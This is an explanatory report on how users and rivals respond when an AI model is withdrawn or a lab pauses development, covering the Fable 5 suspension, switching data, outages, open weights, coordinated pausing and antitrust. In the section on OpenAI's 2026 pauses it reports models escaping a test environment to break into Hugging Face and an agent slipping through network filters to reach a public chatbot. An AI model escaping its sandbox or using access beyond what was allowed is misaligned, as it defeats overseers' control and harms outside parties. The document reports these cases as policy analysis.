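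*ContinuityBench* concludes that gateways have largely solved the problem of getting an answer when a provider fails, but do not ensure that the answer reflects the earlier conversation. The second model can read the whole conversation if the software resends it with each request, but has to start without any part that only the first provider stored. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. If an agent sends an email just before the connection fails, its replacement may send it again. Brokers face the same problem when an exchange fails before confirming a trade.

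### Reasons to stay with one provider

Factors other than price and test scores also affect which model users move to. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied three months of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers one connection to hundreds of models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Gemini was only weeks old and its free version had usage limits, which explains part of the difference. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had strengths the tests missed, or that some coding tools worked better with it.

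Instructions that a developer has refined for one model may work badly with another, and the developer may not find out until the backup is in use. Data rules can also prevent a switch. Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days when people used its most advanced public model, and admitted that this policy had drawbacks for its relations with customers. A company that forbids such storage could not use that model as a backup.

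Many companies also have no second provider ready. Slash, a business card company, reported in *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* that among software firms and startups that spent meaningful amounts on OpenAI or Anthropic, 53.8% used only Anthropic, 30.8% only OpenAI and 15.4% both. Fradkin found that popular applications on OpenRouter used a mix of models, but an application can have thousands of users who each prefer a different one. His finding shows that these applications are connected to several models, but it is weaker evidence of how many users would switch.

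Economists measure switching with the diversion ratio, the share of a product's lost customers who go to a particular alternative. Fradkin's closest evidence comes from the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Use of the previous Claude model fell as people adopted the new one, while use of DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not obviously change. If people have the same preferences when a model is withdrawn, those who lose a new Claude model should mostly return to an older one.

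### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut everyone out because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

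The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. The order therefore applied only to Anthropic, and the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that all its other models remained available.

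Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. Until 7 July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have built their work around it, and going back to an older model was easier than it would have been after a year. The episode shows how people respond to losing a new favourite, which is less disruptive than losing a service they have long relied on.

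### Most programmers went back to an older Claude model

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can label its work with the name of the model that helped. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used these labels to follow 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua measured pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the public site GitHub.

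| Fable 5 users | First three days | During the withdrawal | 2 to 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-labelled pull requests naming Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |

During the withdrawal, 74.6% of these pull requests named Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still available. Before the withdrawal, at most 17.7% did, because the rest named Fable 5. Opus 4.8's share therefore rose by at least 57 percentage points while Fable 5's fell by 81, so at least 70% of the share Fable 5 lost in this group went to Opus 4.8.

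That figure leaves out any work that programmers took to another company, since such work would have no Claude label, so it doesn't measure how much work moved to rivals. The share of all their pull requests with a label fell from 16.5% in Fable 5's first three days to 6.7% during the withdrawal, but it had also been 6.7% before Fable 5 came out. It is therefore more likely that programmers used or credited Claude unusually often while trying the new model, then returned to their old habits, than that they left for rivals. Some could still have switched to rivals for work that they would never have labelled.

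The programmers kept working, whatever they switched to, and each opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 after it. Projects also accepted their work at almost the same rate. Hua compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, and estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the proportion of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3.

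Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8. According to Hua, this gap made so little difference mainly because the older model could already do the tasks that programmers usually give to AI. The acceptance rate also had little room to rise, since more than 90% of the group's pull requests were already accepted, nearly always by the person who had opened them. Some users may have lost time or given up on a hard problem without this affecting the figures. For routine programming, however, Opus 4.8 seems to have been a close substitute.

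### What rivals gained

The clearest figures on rivals come from OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, added up the tokens that users sent to each company's models. The table converts its percentages into approximate volumes, in trillions of tokens a week:

| Week | All models | Anthropic | OpenAI | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 June | 24 | 4.6 (19.1%) | 0.8 (3.4%) | 0 |
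| 9 to 15 June | 29 | 6.0 (20.7%) | 0.8 (2.9%) | 0 |
| 16 to 22 June | 32 | 5.7 (17.7%) | 1.4 (4.3%) | 1.5 (4.7%) |
| 23 to 29 June | 32 | 5.6 (17.6%) | 1.4 (4.5%) | 2.1 (6.7%) |

The article concludes that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), took most of the use that Anthropic lost. But the timing suggests that the launch of GLM-5.2 attracted these users, rather than the withdrawal of Fable 5 sending them there. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the withdrawal, use of Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.1, was slightly below its usual level. It more than quadrupled on Tuesday, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and users moved to the new model within days. If people had been desperate to replace Fable 5, some of them should have tried GLM-5.1 on Monday.

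A popular new model can win users even when its rivals are having no problems. The same article cites research by RAND, a US think tank, which found that Chinese models' share of global use rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek R1's release in early 2025. No American company had withdrawn a comparable model at the time. The withdrawal may still have helped GLM-5.2's launch. Zhipu's model was among the strongest available at its release, and Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the shutdown had raised doubts about the reliability of American AI.

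Use of OpenAI's models on OpenRouter rose by about 0.6 trillion tokens a week, from a low base. Some of that increase could have come from former Fable 5 users, but OpenAI had no equally strong model to offer them. The government had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

These figures do not support a useful leakage rate. Between the second and fourth weeks of June, Anthropic lost about 0.3 trillion tokens a week and its rivals gained about 3.3 trillion. Dividing the gain by the loss gives a rate of about 10, or ten tokens gained by rivals for each one Anthropic lost. Most of that gain must have come from ordinary growth and the new model. If the comparison starts in the first week of June, before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's traffic rose, so there is no loss to divide by.

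If we instead assume that Anthropic would have kept its 20.7% share of a growing market, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week rather than 5.6 trillion. But shares always add up to 100%, so any share Anthropic loses appears as a gain elsewhere, even if its former users simply stopped. The second week is also an awkward starting point because it includes days both with and without Fable 5.

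### Business customers

OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to try different models. Data on business spending cover a more typical group, though less precisely. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, counts how many US businesses pay each AI company. Its figures for June come from *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and those for July from *Cracks in the AI Thesis*:

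| Businesses paying | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| OpenAI | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% |

Anthropic gained customers in the month of the withdrawal and OpenAI did not. This rules out a large number of businesses leaving Anthropic altogether, but the measure would not detect a business that moved half its requests to OpenAI and kept paying both.

Anthropic's share of AI spending on Slash's cards rose from 47.6% in June to 67.9% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 49.9% to 30.0%. But total AI spending roughly doubled in July. Combining the shares with Slash's spending index shows that spending on Anthropic roughly tripled and spending on OpenAI rose by about 25%. Anthropic's recovery therefore did not come at OpenAI's expense, and the change in shares does not establish that customers had moved to OpenAI during the withdrawal and then gone back.

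Some companies may have used OpenAI as a temporary backup. The share of software firms and startups spending meaningful amounts on both companies fell from 26.8% in June to 15.4% in July, as it would if some had added a second provider and later dropped it. Slash published no comparable figure for May, so June may not have been unusual. A few large bills can also change its totals substantially.

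### After Fable 5 returned

Many users did not go back to Fable 5 when they could. Its share of labelled pull requests was 26.9% in the first half of July, about a third of its earlier level. That figure is somewhat too low because another 33.7% had a Claude label that did not name a model, mostly because of one programmer's custom footer. Excluding those pull requests, Fable 5's share was about 41%, still only half its earlier level.

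The withdrawal may have had little to do with this. In the first three days, people were trying something new, whereas in July they had a usage limit and Anthropic's stricter safeguards blocked more harmless requests. When a request was blocked, Anthropic's system told the user and sent it to Opus 4.8 instead, just as gateways automatically switch requests between companies.

Price also mattered. Ramp found that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic over the following month, and 11.4% of their spending there. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost half as much and made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. In late August, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (Hammond, 2026) reported that Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's tools had levelled off at about 11%. If the government had withdrawn Fable 5 later in the summer, most of Anthropic's business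 customers would have had little work to move elsewhere.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

In an earlier case, users in Italy lost a whole service. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the GitHub activity of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. In the first version of their study, Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass internet blocks also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people still using ChatGPT. In a later version with more programmers, the overall output of experienced programmers did not change, as Hua notes when comparing the study with the Fable 5 results.

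Relying on the early figure of one half is risky because the two versions differ. If there was a sharp drop, it was short. The study gives no rate of leakage to other AI services, because it measured programmers' output and not the tools they used. Users also had much poorer alternatives than in 2026, since ChatGPT was four months old and few rival chatbots were available in Italy.

### Withdrawals from China

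American AI companies have also cut off customers in China, with no plan to return. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers there that it would begin blocking their access on 9 July. Within days, Chinese companies including Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu offered free tokens and help moving software to their models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and Zhipu again made an offer to customers who had to leave.

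Such offers make switching easier, and advance notice gives developers time to test a replacement. Both make migration more likely than it was for Fable 5's users, who had no warning. Users also cannot wait out a permanent withdrawal. Most of the lost use in China therefore probably went to Chinese models, but the offers alone do not prove it. Calculating a leakage rate would require knowing how much of OpenAI's traffic came from China, which is hard to count because OpenAI had never officially served the country and much of that traffic came through indirect routes.

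Zhipu used similar tactics in 2026. On 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned, it was promoting a new tool that let GLM-5.2 work as an agent (Shen, 2026, *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry*). A rival that attracts users during a short withdrawal has good reason to try to keep them afterwards.

### When a service breaks down

Users have less time to react to a technical failure than to a withdrawal, and they usually expect the failure to end soon. Someone writing a letter with ChatGPT may come back in an hour. A company whose customer service depends on an AI model may need a replacement within seconds, and a gateway can provide one if the company set it up beforehand.

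The replacement also needs spare capacity. An exchange's computers can match extra orders at little cost, but an AI provider needs scarce, expensive chips to answer each additional request. Suppose provider A handles 60% of all requests, B 30% and C 10%, and each is using 80% of its capacity. If A fails, B can take on another 7.5 percentage points and C another 2.5, which is 10 of the lost 60. The leakage rate therefore cannot exceed about 0.17, even if every user tries to move. If all the displaced requests arrive at once, B and C may slow down or fail for their existing customers too.

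Computing capacity was tight in the summer of 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had originally limited Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it was unsure whether it had enough computing power. During the withdrawal, Anthropic could use the chips that had been running Fable 5 to run Opus 4.8. A company that withdraws one model can use the same chips to serve its users with another, but nobody can use those chips if the whole company fails.

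On 4 June 2024, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity both had problems within hours of a ChatGPT outage. Some observers suspected that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded them. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a coincidence or a separate fault. Proving an overload would require minute-by-minute traffic records from each company, which AI companies, unlike stock exchanges, do not routinely publish.

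Services can also fail together because they depend on the same supplier. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. A user who paid for both in case one failed could have lost access to both. In stock markets, the failure of Nasdaq's shared data feed in 2013 had a similar effect.

### Models that anyone can download

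Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model after its developer stops offering it. Customers without suitable computers can pay any hosting company that has a copy, and can switch to another if that company stops.

Governments have less control over such copies than over a service like Fable 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models typically stay on American servers, while customers abroad only get access. Anthropic could therefore end all use of Fable 5 within hours. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) contrasts this with earlier US controls on encryption software, which people could copy at almost no cost. The government had largely removed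 those controls by 2000.

Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and its licence allows almost any use, but running it privately is difficult. It has 753 billion weights, so even when compressed to one byte per weight, it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, more than nine high-end AI chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold. Most companies would use a hosting provider, and would have to check whether it would have capacity for them in an emergency.

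The quality gap depends on the task. 赵, in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, a Chinese financial news report from June 2026, compared GLM-5.2 with two closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE (long programming tasks) | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| PostTrainBench (training small AI models) | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
| SWE-Marathon (the hardest programming tasks) | 13.0 | 26.0 | not given |

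GLM-5.2 nearly matched Opus 4.8 on the first test but scored half as much on the hardest one. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Fable 5, and Anthropic released two more generations of Opus between July and September. Ramp estimated in its July update that downloadable models were a few months behind the best closed ones.

GLM-5.2's heavy token use offsets part of its price advantage. It cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5, but *Quantitative Analysis* reports that it used about 42,000 tokens on a typical task, against 16,000 for GPT-5.5. A company that switched from GPT-5.5 would have to pay for more than two and a half times as many tokens to do the same work.

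Few American businesses had such a backup in place when Fable 5 disappeared. Ramp estimates that among businesses paying for AI, the share using platforms that offer many models, including downloadable ones, rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July. Of the businesses on these platforms in June, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so even those best prepared to move mostly used downloadable models alongside closed ones. Businesses on the platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with about $11 at the typical business that paid for AI.

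## What happens to AI development when one company or country pauses

Users can switch AI services within seconds, but no rival can take over a paused training run. Developing a stronger model requires chips, staff, money and know-how, which take months to move between companies. A company can also pause work on its next model while it keeps selling the current one.

No leading company or country has yet paused long enough to show how rivals respond. The evidence consists of a few short pauses at OpenAI in 2026 and some signs of how much labs learn from one another.

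### Catching up and speeding up

Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B and pauses for nine months. If B continues at its old pace, it catches up after six months and ends the pause three months ahead. The leakage rate is still zero because it measures only the extra work that rivals do in response to the pause.

A rival can take the lead during a pause even if no work moves to it. Similarly, during the German volatility halts, the smaller venues briefly had all the trading but traded far less than usual. People who warn that a pause helps rivals may mean that rivals will speed up or only that they will get ahead, and evidence for one claim does not establish the other.

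### How a pause could speed rivals up

A lab that pauses for a few weeks keeps its chips and can use them to serve customers or test safeguards. In a long pause, it might order fewer chips or give up rented computing power, and rivals could buy what it no longer needs. As long as chip factories cannot keep up with demand, almost every chip one lab declines will go to another buyer, though perhaps not for training. If chipmakers respond to lower demand by making fewer chips, less computing power will go to other buyers. A government that pauses its own labs can also restrict chip exports, which a company cannot do.

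Chips could matter more as AI takes over research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that if AI systems could build their own successors, computing power or gains in efficiency would determine how fast AI advances. A rival would then gain more from spare chips than from researchers leaving another lab.

If one lab paused, money would probably move to its rivals slowly at first. Customers might leave if the lab's models fell behind, and rivals could spend the new revenue on training. But most of Anthropic's business customers made little use of its best model in the summer of 2026, so few of them would have left over a few months without a new model. Investors could react sooner because they care about future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that August.

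Researchers who want to work on the most capable models might leave a paused lab and take its methods with them. But a pause could also help a lab keep researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left.

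Know-how also spreads when no one pauses. In a plan for cyber defence, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking abilities would not stay within a few American labs for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. This spread counts as leakage only if a pause speeds it up. For example, a lab might explain its decision to pause by revealing what its new model can do, which would show rivals that the ability is achievable.

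### How a pause could slow rivals down

Rivals build on methods that leading labs publish, so a pause could leave them with fewer new ideas to copy. The effect would probably be small at first, since rivals could still use older work and leading labs already keep many of their methods secret.

Rivals can also collect a leading model's answers and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

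It is unclear how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its answer, because the US government wants to stop distillation and Chinese companies want credit for their own research.

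If the official is right, Chinese labs rely on American models somewhat as smaller European venues rely on the main market's prices, and a long American pause would slow them. But if a Chinese lab is four months behind and the best American models stay on sale, it can keep learning from their answers until it catches up and has no better answers to copy. A pause of less than four months would let it close much of the gap without slowing it.

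Willison noted that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. If a crackdown succeeded, Chinese labs would lose access to American models' answers even without a pause, so a pause would do less to slow them.

Rivals might also copy the pause, because their staff or the public demand it or because they discover the same danger in their own models. If enough of them did, the leakage rate would be negative. Even those that carried on might feel less pressure to hurry, though a rival might work harder if it saw a chance to take the lead.

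### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company. OpenAI then restricted its research several times:

| When | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the break-in | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Varied, as OpenAI cleared each type of work separately | Runs without those abilities |
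| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Up to 11 days | ChatGPT and the service for developers |

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had used the two-week pause in August to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. After the two weeks ended, OpenAI still held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

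The September pause began with an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run first and later decided to pause the rest. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the wider decision to 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted only about six days.

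OpenAI's new safeguards may slow it down more than the pauses did. In August it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. On the same budget, it could run those models about 17% less, which over a year is equivalent to stopping for two months.

Rivals did not clearly follow OpenAI's example. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that Anthropic later froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability. The newspaper described these steps as a response to Anthropic's own security incidents, so they are weak evidence that it was following OpenAI. President Trump said in September that the United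 States would not be "putting on brakes".

These pauses were too short to measure leakage. A rival can't order chips, install them and train a model with them in two weeks. Rivals also had little reason to try, since OpenAI kept its chips and staff and intended to resume. OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense, so rivals may have learned the details only after it ended.

Even if a rival had reacted at once, outsiders could not have detected it. AI companies do not publish how much training they do each week. If the rival had done 5% more training than planned for two weeks, its six-month total would have risen by about 0.4%, which would be impossible to separate from ordinary growth. Anthropic released two generations of its Opus model between July and September, but much of the work on them probably came before OpenAI's pauses.

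### The dispute over pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. In its new policy, it warned that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", according to PC Gamer. The paused developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", Fortune (2026) reported.

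In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if every company in democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

The argument is least convincing when the danger comes from the lab that would pause. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environment, so stopping similar runs reduced that risk whatever other labs did. Each lab may also believe that it is the careful one, but they cannot all be right, and each has a financial reason to believe it. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that every lab that believes this will conclude that it should keep going.

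Supporters of pausing alone see benefits beyond the lab itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety problems. She thought a lab should pause for as long as it needs to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than for a fixed period. Williams and Freund argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and could have led others to act. They doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway.

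A pause is credible because it is expensive, but rivals may conclude that the paused lab has poor safeguards and that they can continue because theirs are better. Anthropic made a similar argument in August, saying that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A lab that stops first may also lose bargaining power, since it can no longer offer to stop if others do.

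Williams and Freund accepted part of this reasoning. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever keep its promise, which included an exception for when competitors lacked similar protections. On balance, they preferred that Anthropic state its limits honestly rather than make a promise it would not keep.

Favaro and Clark wrote in June that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider discussion they wanted. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and everyone could verify it.

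A conditional offer to pause requires nothing of a lab until the condition can be met, and nobody can yet verify that a foreign lab has stopped training. If every lab makes the same offer, all of them can sincerely support a pause without any lab pausing. Some observers also doubted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days before it published the proposal. The offer would be more useful if Anthropic specified what evidence it would accept and which developers would have to take part.

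Whether verification would be enough depends on what labs want. The invented scores below show how much a lab values each outcome:

| | The other lab pauses | The other lab continues |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This lab continues | 3 | 1 |

With these scores, a lab does better by pausing if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause. Good verification could give both labs that confidence. But if continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each lab does better by continuing, no matter what the other does. The labs are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and to pause they need a law or a penalty as well as verification.

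Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's offer fits that description less well, because the company would rather pause with the others than race ahead. But Favaro and Clark also warned that any lab that secretly continued could take the lead, which suggests that some labs may prefer to race ahead while the others pause.

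### An illustration: when a pause reduces total risk

Suppose a lab gives up 100 units of development work, each carrying one unit of risk. These numbers are invented. The change in total risk is

−100 + (100 × leakage rate × relative danger),

where relative danger is the risk of a unit of work at a rival compared with the risk at the paused lab.

| Leakage rate | Rivals equally dangerous | Twice as dangerous | Four times as dangerous |
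|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −120 | −140 | −180 |
| 0.2 | −80 | −60 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −50 | 0 | +100 |
| 0.8 | −20 | +60 | +220 |

The pause reduces risk whenever the leakage rate multiplied by the relative danger is less than 1. For the pause to increase risk, rivals would have to be more than five times as dangerous at a leakage rate of 0.2, or more than 1.25 times as dangerous at a rate of 0.8.

The paused lab may also do much of the work later. Suppose it eventually does 80 of the 100 units, with safeguards that halve their risk. The pause then removes 60 units of risk instead of 100. If the leakage rate is 0.2 and each unit of rivals' work is four times as dangerous, rivals add 80 units of risk, so total risk rises by 20 instead of falling by 20.

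The formula leaves out how the pause affects work that rivals were already doing, which is central to Anthropic's argument. Suppose rivals do 300 units of work that are twice as dangerous as the careful lab's, for a total risk of 600. If losing the careful lab's research and example makes that work 20% more dangerous, rivals' risk rises by 120. The pause removes 100 from the careful lab's own risk, so total risk rises by 20 even with no leakage. If rivals instead adopt safeguards that cut their risk by 10%, the pause reduces total risk by 160.

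Much of the dispute over whether one company or country should pause alone is about how the pause would change rivals' safety practices, which a leakage rate does not measure. A lab's own estimate of how dangerous it is compared with its competitors is also hard to trust.

### Pausing research on breaking encryption

In late 2026 the US government asked several labs to pause AI work on mathematics that could help to break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their AI systems were making unexpectedly fast progress on it, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This had alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications.

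Reports differ on how far the labs complied. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Reuters report that all three had, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause.

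The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules. These would require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work at AI companies, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing this research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. In *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Constantin (2026) reported a similar objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

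The joint statement gives this objection some support, because researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses independently, so a third lab may be able to as well. American researchers who stopped looking might then fail to warn the public about a flaw that someone else had already found.

The best argument for a pause is that it gives defenders time. The two companies said the weaknesses did not affect newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the NSA was urging organisations to adopt those standards. Each month without a practical attack lets more organisations switch. A pause could also keep know-how from spreading, since US intelligence officials feared that China would steal the labs' results.

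A rival that needs only an idea to carry out an attack may soon find that idea without help. But if the attack also requires a very large amount of computing power, few besides the three leading American labs could carry it out, and a pause by those labs could delay it considerably. VandeHei's account suggests that computing power still matters, but he does not say how much an attack would need.

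### Proposals to pause together

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more selective scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
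2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and develop safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards.

Alaga and Schuett described several versions, some more binding than others. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or all hire the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses. In the strictest version, the law would require them to pause.

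The scheme could make it easier for a lab to admit that its model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to pause while competitors carried on, which gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached the policy's danger threshold. In a joint scheme, competitors with similar models would have to stop too, which would give them an incentive to dispute the finding or argue that their own models were different.

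A joint scheme for pausing also needs tests that give clear results. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available before longer studies finished. A joint scheme would have to specify what happens when results are inconclusive. Labs that could see a trigger coming might also rush, as some traders may before a halt.

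Later proposals focused more on verification between countries. Favaro and Clark wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for when a pause starts and ends and who decides. They compared such a pause to arms control, but warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which they cited as a precedent for verification, depended on decades of work to build systems and trust.

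In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and acknowledged that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Zvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, five state legislators (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent verification, rather than wait for an international framework. The two-page statement does not specify a trigger or a penalty. An agreement among American labs would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information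 on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but not to pause development.

### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons. Felstead argued that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

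The legal risk depends on which of Alaga and Schuett's versions of a pause the labs adopt. A lab that decides for itself to pause faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal agreement between labs carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another's output. As Felstead noted, the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also help prove that an agreement exists.

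Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thought that a court might be more sympathetic if the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market. Even so, a lab could spend years in court and have to pay triple damages if it lost.

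The first lawsuit came before any formal agreement to slow down. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The claim looks hard to prove because US antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, and "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government action. The case may still discourage labs from discussing a pause in private.

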